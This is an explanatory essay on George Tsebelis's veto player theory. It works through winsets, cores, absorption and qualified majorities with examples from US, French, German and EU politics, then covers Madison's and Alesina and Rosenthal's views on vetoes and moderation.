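# Veto player theory: how the number of people who must agree affects what policy can do

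## What a veto player is, and how political scientists picture a policy choice

Veto player theory is a political science theory about decisions that need the consent of more than one person or body. Its central claim is that how much a government can change policy depends on how many must agree and how much their preferences differ. George Tsebelis, a Greek-American political scientist at the University of Michigan, named the theory and gave it its standard form in the 1990s. Researchers have since applied it to labour law, budgets, constitutional amendments and the European Union.

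An ordinary American law is an example of such a decision. The House of Representatives and the Senate must each pass the same text by a majority, so either chamber can stop it. The president can also stop it by refusing to sign, unless two thirds of the votes in each chamber are for enacting it anyway. The Senate's filibuster, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) explained, stops most bills that lack 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can usually stop a law too.

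A bill can fail even when both chambers of Congress support it. In 2025 both chambers unanimously passed a bill to help 39 Colorado communities pay for a 130-mile drinking-water pipeline. It would have removed the interest on their repayments and given them longer to pay (The Washington Times, 2026). President Trump vetoed it in December, objecting in his veto message that the project's cost had grown from $249 million to $1.3 billion (Congressional Record, 2026). In January 2026 the House voted 248 to 177 to override him (Washington Examiner, *Trump's second-term vetoes stay intact after House fails to override*). A two-thirds majority required 284 votes, so the old repayment terms stayed in force.

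### Who counts as a veto player

A veto player is a person or collective body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, sorted them into two kinds. Institutional veto players, such as the American president, House and Senate, get their veto from the constitution. Partisan veto players are parties whose support a governing majority needs, such as the members of a coalition government in Western Europe. Tsebelis quotes a leader of the Danish liberal party on being part of a coalition: "We could stop everything we did not like."

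Partisan veto players are more loosely defined than institutional ones. No constitution says that a junior coalition partner must approve a bill, and Tsebelis concedes that its approval is, strictly speaking, neither necessary nor sufficient. In 1980s Italy, five parties shared the government, but two of them, the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, had enough seats together to outvote the other three. Italian deputies also used the secret ballot to defeat their own government's bills. Tsebelis counts every coalition party anyway, because a partner whom the others ignore can resign and force them to form a new government. That is a judgement about how politics usually works, and someone could accept the theory while disputing a particular count.

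A person can also have a veto under one procedure but not another. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the example of François Mitterrand, the Socialist president of France, who for a time faced a right-wing parliamentary majority. The majority tried to pass measures as government ordinances, which need the president's signature, and Mitterrand refused to sign. It then put the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

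The status quo is the policy that applies if the veto players fail to agree. It is usually the existing policy, but Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be the more exact term. The difference matters when a policy has an expiry date. If a temporary tax cut lapses in December and nobody can agree on what should follow, taxes rise.

### Policies as points on a line

Political scientists represent policies as positions in a space to work out who will accept which policies. The simplest space is a line, such as a range of tax rates.

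In 2021 the American federal tax rate on company profits was 21 percent. President Biden proposed 28, according to Axios' *Stymied by Sinema* (2021), and Senate Democrats had been leaning toward a compromise of about 25. Roll Call's *Tax rates tug of war threatens budget package progress* (2021) reported that the House's bill had 26.5 and that Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator, would accept 25. Another Democratic senator, Kyrsten Sinema, would accept no increase, according to the law firm Brownstein. The Democrats were using a budget procedure that cannot be filibustered, but the Senate was split 50–50, so without Republican votes they needed all of their own senators, which gave Manchin and Sinema each a veto.

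Each player has an ideal point, the policy that player likes best. The standard assumption is that a player always prefers whichever of two policies lies closer to that point. This is enough to work out what each player would accept. Call the status quo *q* and the ideal point *i*. The player is exactly as happy with *q* as with the point at the same distance on the other side, which is 2*i* − *q*, and prefers everything in between to the status quo. For Biden, with *i* = 28 and *q* = 21, the far point is 35. Treating the reported positions as ideal points gives this:

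| Player | Reported position | Rates preferred to 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | 28% | above 21%, below 35% |
| House majority | 26.5% | above 21%, below 32% |
| Manchin | 25% | above 21%, below 29% |
| Sinema | 21% | none |

Biden, the House and Manchin would all prefer any rate between 21 and 29 percent to the existing one. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that all the required players prefer to the existing one the winset. If Sinema must also agree, the winset is empty. By late October, Biden said he expected the rate to stay at 21 percent, according to Brownstein's *Taxation & Representation, October 26, 2021*.

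The example also shows how hard it is to place real people on the line. Manchin would accept a rate of 25, but it wasn't necessarily his favorite. If it was the highest rate he would take over 21, then the closer-is-better assumption puts his ideal point halfway between the two, at 23. Sinema's refusal fits an ideal point of 21, but it fits 18 just as well, since someone who wanted a tax cut would also reject every increase. Both senators were also bargaining, so they had reason to misstate what they wanted. These uncertainties don't change the prediction here, because Sinema blocks a rise on any reading, but they could in a closer case.

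Tsebelis says in a footnote to the 1995 article that this assumption is a simplification, because a real legislator may care whether a budget is too high or too low, not only how far off it is. Biden, for example, probably would not have been indifferent between 21 percent and 35.

Many policy choices involve more than one question, so a single line can't represent them. Sinema's office argued that higher rates would do nothing about tax avoidance, and Biden was open to a minimum tax on companies. Someone who rejects every change in tax rates may still welcome a minimum tax. With two questions, the line becomes a plane. Tsebelis's example puts the defence budget on one axis and the social security budget on the other. The policies that a player prefers to the status quo then fill a circle around the player's ideal point, with the status quo on its edge.

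A larger omission is trade between issues. A senator might accept a tax rise she dislikes in return for a promise about something else. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, excludes such deals, though they do happen, because allowing them would make almost any outcome acceptable to somebody and systematic analysis impossible. That is a reasonable choice for a first model, though it leaves out much of what legislators do. The pipeline vote poses a similar problem. Nobody in the House had objected to the bill when it passed, but 177 members later voted to let the veto stand. They had probably not changed their minds about water in Colorado. CBS News' *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously* described Republicans as largely sticking by the president, and a line that shows only repayment terms cannot represent that loyalty.

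Tsebelis wants to explain policy stability, which he defines as the difficulty of making a significant change to the status quo. When one person decides alone, policy sits at that person's ideal point and moves whenever they change their mind or lose the job. Requiring another person's agreement can remove options for change but never add any. Being able to change policy doesn't guarantee change, however, because a lone ruler who is content with the status quo will keep it.

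Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad. People who like the status quo will want institutions that protect it, and people who dislike it will want institutions that can change it. He gives established civil rights as an example of a status quo people would want to protect, and the old regimes of France and South Africa as examples of ones they would want to change.

### Where the idea came from

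In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished the "power of resolving", which is the right to make rules or amend other people's, from the "power of rejecting", which is the right to annul what others have resolved. He wanted the king to have only the power of rejecting. He wanted the same limit on the nobles' chamber in matters such as taxes, where there was most to gain from bribing the nobles. In the England he described, the two chambers check each other and the executive checks both. He recognized that powers arranged like this should settle into "a state of repose or inaction", and replied that human affairs force them to move, "but still in concert". Tsebelis took up roughly the question of how far they can move in concert.

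James Madison introduced the idea of distance in *The Federalist 62* (1788), one of the essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He argued that the more two chambers differ, the less likely they are to join in a bad scheme. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but historians generally attribute it to Madison.) Madison hoped that having two chambers would produce better and steadier laws, but admitted that requiring both to agree might sometimes do harm.

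The modern work began with a puzzle about majority voting. Suppose three legislators decide two questions at once by majority, and their ideal points do not lie on a straight line. Whatever the status quo, some pair of them prefers another policy, and whatever that pair adopts, another pair can overturn, so in theory policy need never settle. Hammond and Miller (1987), in *The Core of the Constitution*, showed that a second chamber and an executive veto tend to remove this instability, and that the power to override the veto tends to restore some of it. The "core" of the title is the set of policies that cannot be replaced once they are in force. On balance, they expected the American combination of two chambers, a veto and an override to be stable.

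Ellen Immergut's *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990) studied vetoes through the history of health policy in Switzerland, France and Sweden. In 1929 all three governments did no more than subsidise voluntary health insurance. By 1970 Switzerland had still not managed to enact national health insurance, France had enacted it along with controls on doctors' fees, and Sweden had gone further and put all hospital doctors on salary. Leading private doctors had fought such plans in all three countries. Swedish doctors lost the most, though they should have done well if the profession's strength had decided the matter. They were the scarcest of the three, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 against 710 in Switzerland, and over 90 percent of them belonged to one association.

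Immergut argues that doctors won where they had somewhere to get the government's decision overturned. Sweden's Social Democrats had majorities in both houses, so doctors could not overturn a decision once the cabinet had made it. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no stable majority, so doctors could put pressure on parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed. Immergut concludes that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies". The comparison covers only three countries, which also differ in many other ways, so it is better evidence against the belief that doctors get their way everywhere than for the claim that vetoes are the whole cause. It does make clear that a lobby, however rich, is not itself a veto player and has to find one to block a policy.

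Tsebelis's 1995 article and 2002 book turned these ideas into a way to compare any two political systems. He objected that political scientists classified countries as presidential or parliamentary, two-party or multiparty, and one-chamber or two-chamber, and debated each distinction separately. For example, Juan Linz blamed the breakdown of democracy in Chile on its presidential system, while Donald Horowitz blamed the plurality rule for electing presidents. Chile had both, so the case could not settle the argument. These categories also gave no way to compare the United States, which has a president, two chambers and two weak parties, with Denmark, which has a parliamentary government, one chamber and many strong parties.

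Counting veto players allows different political systems to be compared on one measure, and it groups countries differently from the usual classifications. Classifying countries by type of government separates the United States from Britain, Italy and Greece. Classifying them by party system puts the United States with Britain, and Italy with Greece. Tsebelis grouped the United States with Italy, because both had many veto players, and Britain with Greece, because a single party usually governed alone in each. He expected large policy changes to be difficult in the United States and Italy, despite their other differences.

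### Four views of what vetoes do

Tsebelis argues that the more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept, so existing policy tends to stay in place. In an older view, associated with Madison, requiring many people to agree moves policy towards the middle, because a proposal must satisfy people who want different things. Critics of vetoes reply that vetoes protect whoever gains from existing policy, since those people need only one friendly veto player to block a change. Others think the number of veto players matters less than what those players stand to gain or lose and what they can offer one another.

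These views are easy to confuse because "stable" and "moderate" both suggest caution. A stable policy is hard to change, while a moderate one is near the centre of what the people it governs want. If the centre of American opinion on company taxes in 2021 had been 26 percent, Sinema's refusal would have kept the rate stable at 21, well away from the centre. Had the rate started at 26, the same four players would have kept it there, because Biden and the House would have refused any cut and Sinema any rise. Tsebelis likewise expects many veto players to keep budget deficits high in Italy, where they were already high, and low in Switzerland, where they were already low.

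## Tsebelis's theory: why more distant veto players leave less room for change

Tsebelis's theory is mostly geometry. He predicts that policy will change less when there are more veto players and they are further apart, and he derives this from the overlap between the sets of policies that each player would accept.

### The winset and the core on a line

Suppose the policy is the share of childcare costs that the state pays, from 0 to 100 percent, and the status quo is 40. Two parties govern together, and each has a veto. One party's ideal point is 50 and the other's is 70. The party at 50 prefers anything between 40 and 60 to the status quo, and the party at 70 prefers anything between 40 and 100. Both would accept anything between 40 and 60, so that is the winset.

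Now suppose they also need the consent of a third party:

| Third party's ideal point | What it prefers to 40 | Winset for all three |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 60 |
| 42 | 40 to 44 | 40 to 44 |
| 35 | 30 to 40 | empty |

At 60 the third party makes no difference, because it would accept everything the other two could agree on. At 42 it would accept only a small increase. At 35 it wants a cut, which the others refuse, so nothing can change.

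The third party never enlarges the winset, because any policy that all three players prefer to the status quo is also one that two of them prefer. But the number of players is a poor guide to how much room for change they leave. If the parties at 50 and 70 shared power with ten others whose ideal points lay between theirs, the winset would stay the same, but a single partner at 35 would leave no policy that all three prefer to the status quo.

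The winset depends on the status quo, but the core does not. With parties at 50 and 70, the core runs from 50 to 70. If the state paid 55 percent, the party at 50 would block any rise and the party at 70 would block any cut. Outside the core, the parties can agree to change the state's share, raising it from 40 or cutting it from 80. Adding a third party at 35 extends the core to between 35 and 70, which includes the status quo of 40. When every player on a line has a veto, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, so its length equals the ideological range.

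A longer core means that more policies cannot be changed, but a wider range does not always shrink the winset. If the party at 70 moved to 95, the winset from 40 would still be 40 to 60, because the party at 50 sets the limit. The move would matter only if the state already paid more than 70 percent. If the state paid 80 percent, for example, parties at 50 and 70 could agree to cut its share to anything above 60, but parties at 50 and 95 could not agree on any change.

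Two parties that are close together can leave less room for change than two that are far apart. If the status quo is at 40, parties at 41 and 45 could move policy only to a point below 42, while parties at 60 and 95 could move it almost to 80. Tsebelis's proposition about distance therefore claims only that moving one player directly away from another never enlarges the winset. Comparing countries by ideological range assumes that the status quo falls inside a long core more often than inside a short one. That assumption seems reasonable over many laws, but it can fail for any one of them.

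The winset also doesn't determine which of its policies will pass. That depends largely on who makes the proposal. Chen and Ordeshook (1998), in *Veto games*, modelled players who take turns proposing policies and who all have a veto. They found an equilibrium, where no player could gain by acting differently alone. In it, the opening proposal is better for everyone than the status quo, and no further change would suit everyone. For the parties at 50 and 70, that proposal would be between 50 and 60. It couldn't be 45, because both parties would still want to go higher. Tsebelis usually predicts only the range of policies that could pass, because researchers often don't know exactly who makes the proposal or what that player wants.

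### Two issues at once

With two issues, the ranges become circles. Suppose two parties must agree on a defence budget and a social security budget, each measured from an arbitrary zero. Both want social security at 0. On defence, one wants −*d* and the other wants *d*, so the distance between them is 2*d*. The status quo is (0, 1), which is halfway between the parties on defence and 1 above what both want on social security.

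The status quo lies at a distance *R* from each party's ideal point, where *R*² = *d*² + 1 by Pythagoras' theorem. Each party prefers anything inside a circle of radius *R* around its ideal point, and the winset is the overlap of the two circles. The circles cross at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a line between those points cuts the overlap into two equal slices. Each slice is a sector of a circle, with area *R*² arccos(*d*/*R*), minus a triangle of area *d*. The winset's area is therefore 2*R*² arccos(*d*/*R*) − 2*d*.

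| *d* | Area of the winset | Width (defence) | Height (social security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 2 |

Going from *d* = 0 to *d* = 3 removes about 86 percent of the options. Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure policy stability, for several reasons. The more policies the players would accept, the more likely it is that one of them also meets some outside constraint. If changing a law takes effort, players won't bother for a slight improvement. He also argues that a small winset rules out major changes.

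The example is an exception to that last claim. As the parties move apart, the winset gets thinner, but its height stays at 2. However much they disagree about defence, they can still cut social security all the way to the level both want. A single number for ideological range, such as the gap between two parties on a left-right scale, can hide an agreement like this.

If social security already stood at 0, the status quo would lie on the line between the two ideal points. The circles would only touch, so the winset would be empty. That line is the core for two players. For three players whose ideal points are not on one line, the core is the triangle between those points. A third party at (0, 2), which wants to spend more on social security, would put the actual status quo inside the triangle and stop every change.

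Tsebelis gives France as an example of a real coalition with distant partners. The Socialists governed there with the Communists from 1981 to 1984. He says that the two parties could not agree on policy changes, and that the Socialists had to get rid of the Communists to enact an austerity programme. The timing fits his account badly, because the government announced its main austerity plan in March 1983, when it still had Communist ministers. Either the Communists disliked the plan less than their position suggests, or they preferred accepting it to leaving office.

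### Why a player in the middle changes nothing

A party at 60, between partners at 50 and 70, has a legal veto but never a reason to use it against a change they both want. Tsebelis says the other players "absorb" such a party. In 1995 he disregarded an extra player only if it had the same position as another. In 2000 he extended the rule to any player whose ideal point lies among those of the others, using a proof he credits to Macartan Humphreys. On a line, "among" means between the lowest and the highest, and on a plane, it means inside the figure formed by joining the others' ideal points.

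The proof starts by supposing that the rule is false, so that Ann stands inside the figure and still blocks a policy X that everyone else prefers to the status quo. A straight line runs from the status quo to X, and a second line crosses it at right angles, halfway along. Everyone on X's side of the second line is nearer to X and prefers it, while everyone on the other side prefers the status quo.

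All the other players must therefore be on X's side of the fence, while Ann is on the fence or beyond it. Because the fence is straight, the figure formed by joining the other players' positions also lies entirely on X's side. Ann can't be inside that figure, which contradicts the starting assumption. The argument also works for three or more issues, with a flat surface in place of the fence.

Tsebelis's proposition about distance follows from the absorption rule. Suppose a party moves directly away from its partner, so that its old position lies between the partner and its new position. Anything the two would both accept now, the party would also have accepted from its old position. So the move opens no new options, and it may close some.

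A party that is centrist on one issue is not necessarily absorbed by the others, because it may not stand between them on another issue. In the budget example, a party at (0, 0.8) is halfway between its partners on defence but wants more social security spending than either of them. It would accept a cut in that spending from 1 only as far as 0.6, so its veto still limits change.

### How to count veto players

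Tsebelis's method for counting veto players has three steps. The researcher first lists the bodies and office-holders whose consent the constitution requires. If the same parties always make up the majority in one of those bodies, the researcher replaces the body with those parties. Finally, the researcher removes any player whom the others absorb.

The list includes only bodies that can stop a law. The upper chambers of Britain and Austria can delay laws but not block them, so neither counts as a veto player. The French president counts as one for government ordinances but not for ordinary laws.

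When the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp, the president's ideal point lies among those of the governing parties. They absorb him as a veto player, so an ordinance is no harder to pass than a law. During periods of cohabitation, when the two came from different camps, Mitterrand's ideal point lay outside the range of the right-wing parties. He therefore counted as an additional veto player until they switched to ordinary bills. In his book chapter *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025), Tsebelis gives the general rule that an alternative procedure never shrinks the winset, because the players can always ignore it.

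The number of veto players in Germany depends on the law and on the last few state elections. Its upper house, the Bundesrat, represents the states. By the mid-1990s more than half of federal laws needed its consent, and it had no veto over the rest. For most of the post-war period, the small Free Democratic Party governed with either the Christian Democrats or the Social Democrats. Tsebelis counts two veto players when the governing parties also control the Bundesrat and three when the opposition does.

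His later absorption rule makes it less straightforward to count that third player. He places the Free Democrats between the two large parties. Suppose they govern with the Christian Democrats while the Social Democrats control the Bundesrat. On a single left-right line, the two large parties then absorb the Free Democrats, which leaves two veto players, the same number as before but much farther apart. In 2000, Tsebelis still counted "two or three" for Germany. Three would be right on an issue such as public spending if the Free Democrats wanted less of it than either large party. A table with one number for each country and year can't show such differences between issues.

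The method also leaves out people and institutions that sometimes stop policies without belonging to a chamber or a governing party. Tsebelis mentions courts, armies, farmers' lobbies and the chairman of the US Senate's armed services committee, who successfully opposed one of the first President Bush's nominations and President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve in the military. For comparisons between countries, Tsebelis assumes that such cases cancel out over many issues and years, but he tells anyone studying a single case to include them. However, a powerful court or army may stop policies on many issues for decades, and its effect would not then cancel out.

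### Bodies that decide by majority

A president is one person, but a chamber or party has many members, who may disagree. The preferred policies of three legislators might lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with the status quo in the middle. If each legislator had a veto, policy could not change. If two votes are enough, any of the three pairs can move policy towards the side of the triangle that joins them, and even some way past it, so policy might go in three directions.

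The same applies to parties in a parliament. Tsebelis considers five parties, each with a fifth of the seats. If any three can combine to pass a law, no party has a veto, and the winset includes everything that some group of three would accept. If three of the parties form a lasting coalition, each of them gets a veto, and the winset shrinks to what all three would accept. A stable government majority therefore makes policy harder to change than shifting majorities do. This can hold even if stable majorities help get things done, as people often say, because Tsebelis considers only which changes the members would accept, not how long it takes to assemble a new majority for each law.

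Tsebelis borrows the idea of the yolk to treat a whole chamber as if it were one person. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every straight line with fewer than half of the members on each side. For the three legislators, it is the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. If all the lines cross at one point, the yolk has no width, and the chamber behaves like a single person at that point.

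Otherwise the chamber behaves like a slightly flexible person at the centre of the yolk. Suppose the yolk has radius *r* and the status quo is a distance *s* from its centre. A single person at the centre would accept no policy further than *s* from the centre, but a majority might accept policies up to *s* + 2*r* from it. In the triangle, the status quo is at the centre, so *s* is 0, and each side is *r* away. The two legislators at the ends of a side prefer a point just short of the status quo's mirror image across that side, which is 2*r* from the centre.

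The yolk usually shrinks as the number of members grows. For a referendum with millions of voters, Tsebelis treats its size as practically zero, so the whole electorate can enter the theory as one player. Other veto players can therefore absorb the electorate. If the voters' central position lies between those of two chambers that must both agree, a compulsory referendum adds no further constraint, because the voters would accept anything both chambers passed.

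Tsebelis pictures American government as a triangle with the president, the House and the Senate at its corners. If each were a single person, no policy inside the triangle could change. Because the chambers vote by majority, they accept a slightly wider range of policies than a single person would, which may leave room for small changes. He thinks this explains why Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while small changes were possible afterwards. He didn't measure where the three stood on health care, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

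Tsebelis had read the same period differently in 1995, when he argued that Clinton and the Democratic majorities in both chambers agreed on at least some issues and should count as one veto player on those issues. As preliminary evidence, he wrote that the new administration had eliminated "deadlock". By 2000 he described them as three players who were close together but not identical. The later description seems better, but a researcher who already knows a bill's outcome can easily be tempted to choose the count that fits it.

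### Why internal agreement matters

Tsebelis calls a body cohesive if its members want similar things. Under simple majority voting, cohesion makes policy more stable. A divided party has a larger yolk, so different majorities inside it may accept different changes, which gives a proposal more ways to pass. The size of the yolk depends on how the members' positions are arranged as well as how far apart they are. If the positions are far apart but spread evenly around the leader's, the yolk stays small and the party acts much as its leader would.

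Tsebelis distinguishes cohesion from discipline, which is a party's ability to make its members vote together in parliament. A party whose members disagree in private can still be disciplined. How much room for policy change such a party leaves depends on when its members settle their differences. If they agree on a platform before coalition talks begin, or if the leaders sign a deal without consulting them, the party negotiates as if it had a single ideal point. If the leaders strike a deal and then put it to their parties, they have more possible deals to choose from, because different majorities within a party might approve different ones.

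Leaders therefore have reasons to prefer one order over the other. A leader who is closer to the coalition partners than the party is will want to negotiate first and seek the party's approval later. A leader who is further away will want the party to vote first, and can then tell the partners that the party has left no room for concessions. Tsebelis adds that even a leader close to the partners may want to be constrained at the start, to avoid conceding too much early.

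### Qualified majorities

Some decisions need more than half the votes. Tsebelis's 2025 chapter gives an example with seven legislators whose ideal points are the whole numbers from 1 to 7. The table gives the core under different rules, and the winset if the status quo is 1.5.

| Votes needed | Core | Winset from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 only | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
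| 6 of 7 | 2 to 6 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 to 7 | empty |

Each extra vote needed for an increase brings in a more reluctant legislator. If four votes are needed, they can come from the legislators at 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the one at 4 is the hardest to please. If five are needed, the hardest to please is the legislator at 3, and if six are needed, it is the one at 2. If all seven must agree, every legislator has a veto, and the one at 1 refuses any increase.

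When policy options lie on a line, a few such pivotal members determine the outcome. In *Veto Games*, a paper about Congress and the president, two or three of them can therefore represent the whole legislature. The paper also compares an absolute veto with one that the legislature can override. A veto has no effect if a simple majority can override it. Even if an override requires a unanimous vote, the veto is weaker than an absolute one, because the president can't stop a change that every legislator wants.

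The effect of cohesion under these rules is the opposite of its effect under simple majority voting. If the seven legislators moved closer together, to 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and so on up to 4.6, the core under the five-vote rule would shrink from 3–5 to 3.8–4.2, and many more policies would be open to change. Disagreement creates more possible majorities when a body needs only half its votes, but it mainly adds people who might refuse when the body needs nearly all of them.

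A high threshold can also prevent a large shift in opinion from changing policy. Tsebelis imagines that five of the seven legislators move to the right, three of them further right than anyone in the old parliament, while those at 1 and 2 do not move. If a change needs six votes, the legislator at 2 must still agree to any move to the right, so nothing that was in the core can change. If it needs five, the legislator who started at 3 is pivotal. If she has moved only to 3.3, only the policies between 3 and 3.3 leave the core.

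Slovenia's constitution requires two thirds of parliament to change the electoral system, while in France an ordinary law is enough. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, notes that the French switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back again in 1986. A low threshold allows such reversals but doesn't cause them. Tsebelis therefore expects constitutions that are hard to amend to have uniformly few significant amendments, and those that are easy to amend to vary widely in how many they have, because some countries will use the opportunity and others won't.

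Until the mid-1980s, the European Union's governments usually acted only by unanimous agreement, which gave each member a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting for many decisions. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of laws followed and that the single market was complete within five years. The new rule probably helped, but the same treaty set the end of 1992 as the deadline for the single market, so the governments that signed it presumably already wanted much of this legislation.

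Under the 2001 Treaty of Nice, a Union decision had to meet three thresholds: a qualified majority of the governments' weighted votes, a majority of the countries, and the support of governments representing 62 percent of the population. In *The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe*, Yataganas and Tsebelis examined a 2003 proposal to drop the weighted votes and lower the population requirement to 60 percent. Removing one requirement and relaxing another can't shrink the winset, and they concluded that the proposal would make decisions easier.

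When a body requires an absolute majority, its threshold can be higher in practice than its rules suggest. An absolute majority is more than half of all members, including those who are away. If a share *a* of the members is absent or abstains, a proposal needs more than ½ ÷ (1 − *a*) of the remaining votes. In a chamber of 600, an absolute majority is always 301. If a quarter of the members are away, 450 remain, and a proposal needs about two thirds of them. If a third are away, it needs about three quarters. If only 301 are present, a single vote against defeats it.

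Some amendments in the European Parliament need an absolute majority, meaning a majority of all members, so they can fail even if most of those present support them. Members may miss votes because they divide their time between Strasbourg, Brussels and their constituencies, and some also hold other jobs, such as mayor. Tsebelis reports that the Parliament's leaders therefore made reducing absenteeism a top priority and moved votes to Wednesdays.

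Refusing a party's votes can make a simple majority rule work like a qualified majority rule. Governments in France's Fourth Republic often declared that they would not count Communist votes in their favour, which turned those votes into abstentions. A party that opposes every law has much the same effect. If six parties of equal size sit in parliament and one always votes no, a majority needs four of the other five. The filibuster in the American Senate also works as a qualified majority rule.

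### What the theory assumes

In the geometry, each player's ideal point is fixed, so players don't persuade one another or shift position because an election is near. Tsebelis compares institutions to "shells" and says that the outcomes depend on who occupies them, so a researcher has to find out what the occupants want. Ganghof (2003) divides quantitative research on veto players into studies that assume what the players want and studies that try to measure it, and groups Tsebelis's own theory with the second kind.

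The circles assume that each player gives every issue the same weight. If all the players care twice as much about defence as about social security, little changes, because stretching one axis turns their ovals back into circles. If they weigh the issues differently from one another, absorption can fail. In the earlier example, the two parties were at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with the status quo at (0, 1). Suppose a third party at (0, 0), between them, gives defence twenty times as much weight as social security. The other two would both accept (0.3, 0), which cuts social security to the level everyone wants and raises defence a little. The third party would refuse, because it dislikes even this small rise in defence more than it likes the cut in social security. Parties that care intensely about one subject are common, so this is a real weakness in the rule.

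Tsebelis excludes side payments, such as a promise of support on some future question, but still allows trades within a package. If the players decide childcare and taxes together, both issues are axes of the same space, and a party that dislikes the childcare plan may accept it to get a tax cut. The theory leaves out any favour that isn't on the axes. For the core, Tsebelis also takes from cooperative game theory the assumption that players can hold one another to their agreements. Critics think these omissions cover most of what decides whether a deal happens.

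### Whether stability is good

Tsebelis refuses to call policy stability good or bad, because the rules that protect a good policy inside the core also protect a bad one there. He calls this a tautology and says he has been surprised by how often people ignore it. He observes that political scientists have mainly wanted governments that can respond when conditions change, while economists have mainly wanted governments that can credibly promise to leave the rules alone.

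Even an event outside a government's control does not always call for a change in policy. When oil prices rise, an oil-importing country may need to change its policies quickly, while an oil-producing country may do best to keep its policies as they are. Tsebelis doubts that people could ever agree on how fast institutions should respond, even where a large majority agrees on what it wants.

This advice is easier to use for judging a policy than for designing a constitution. Someone who writes a constitution can't know what the status quo will be in fifty years, so liking or disliking it is not much of a guide. They have to guess whether future governments are more likely to ruin good policies or repair bad ones. Tsebelis advises designers not to seek both stability and easy change from the same rules. He also criticizes Americans who admire their constitution but blame Congress and the president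 when little happens, since the constitution was meant to have that effect.

A country can still use different rules for different subjects. In the United States, three veto players must agree on an ordinary law, but monetary policy is left to the Federal Reserve, whose members decide by simple majority and can act quickly. Scandinavian countries did the reverse with wages. Single parties often governed there with few obstacles, but a wage settlement also needed the agreement of employers and unions.

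## The case that vetoes make policy moderate

Tsebelis mostly predicts how far policy can move, but under the older view associated with Madison, we should expect policy to end up somewhere between the positions of the people who must agree.

### Madison on factions

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison worried about factions, which he defined as groups united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. A minority faction didn't trouble him much, because although it might "clog the administration", the majority could vote it down. But a majority faction could use the government to get what it wanted, such as paper money or the abolition of debts.

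Madison's remedy was a large country. A small society contains few interests, so one of them often makes up a majority. With the greater number of interests in a large society, a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone, and even if it does, its members will struggle to find one another and act together. He added that people with dishonourable plans trust each other less as the number of people whose agreement they need goes up. That remark is the closest the essay comes to a theory of vetoes. The rest of the argument would work just as well with one chamber and simple majority voting.

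In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued for two legislative branches, chosen in different ways, and for giving office-holders personal motives to resist each other: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He had doubts about giving the executive an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones. Because the country had so many interests, he expected that a majority of the whole society could seldom form except around "justice and the general good".

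The two essays make their strongest case when read together. A group with a one-sided plan needs allies, and some of those allies owe their jobs to different voters. To get their consent, the group has to drop the parts of the plan they can't accept.

Madison's goal differed somewhat from moderation, if a moderate policy is one near the centre of what people want. Suppose 60 percent of citizens are debtors who want to cancel all debts. The median citizen, who has half the population on either side, is then a debtor too, so cancelling debts is the centrist policy. Madison wanted institutions that would stop that policy. A veto for the creditors might be just, but it would keep policy away from what the median citizen wants. His goal and moderation are more compatible when the threat comes from a party far from the centre, which is the case that modern models consider.

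### Voters who balance one party against another

*A Theory of Divided Government* (Alesina and Rosenthal, 1996) starts from voters who find both parties too extreme. A candidate can't reassure these voters by promising to be moderate, because they know that a president will do what he likes once he is in office, as Alesina and Rosenthal had argued in *Partisan Cycles in Congressional Elections and the Macroeconomy* (1988). But they can give the other party more power in the legislature.

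The model treats policy as a weighted average of the president's position and the legislature's. Suppose the parties are at 30 and 70, and the president has a weight of 0.6. If the party at 70 controls both branches, policy is 70. If a president at 70 faces a legislature at 30, policy is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54. A voter at 50 would much prefer 54 to the policy of either party governing alone.

The legislature's position can also depend on how many votes each party wins. If the opposition's share is *V*, the legislature stands at 70 − 40*V* and policy is 70 − 16*V*, so policy falls to 54 only if the opposition wins every vote. Voters who find policy too high want the opposition to do better, so the dividing line between the two parties' voters, *c*, settles where policy is. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the opposition's share is *c*/100. Solving *c* = 70 − 16 × (*c*/100) then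 gives a policy of about 60, with the opposition winning about 60 percent of the vote.

The president's party loses ground because voters between 50 and 60 switch sides. They are closer to 70 than to 30, so they chose this president. But they want a policy somewhat below the one they are getting, so they vote for the other party at the midterm election. In this example the president's party falls from 50 percent of the vote to about 40. The president's party usually loses ground in real midterms too. Brian Knight, an economist at Brown University, lists 1934, 1998 and 2002 as the only midterm years from 1876 through 2010 in which it did not lose seats in Congress.

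The weak point is Alesina and Rosenthal's assumption of averaging. In their 1988 paper, policy shifts in proportion to the opposition's vote, but a veto can only block change. If the president is at 70, the legislature is at 30 and existing policy is 65, the president will reject any lower figure and the legislature any higher one, so policy stays at 65. Vetoes can produce 54, but only from particular starting points. For example, if existing policy were 86 and the legislature could make a final offer, it would offer just over 54, the lowest figure the president would prefer to 86.

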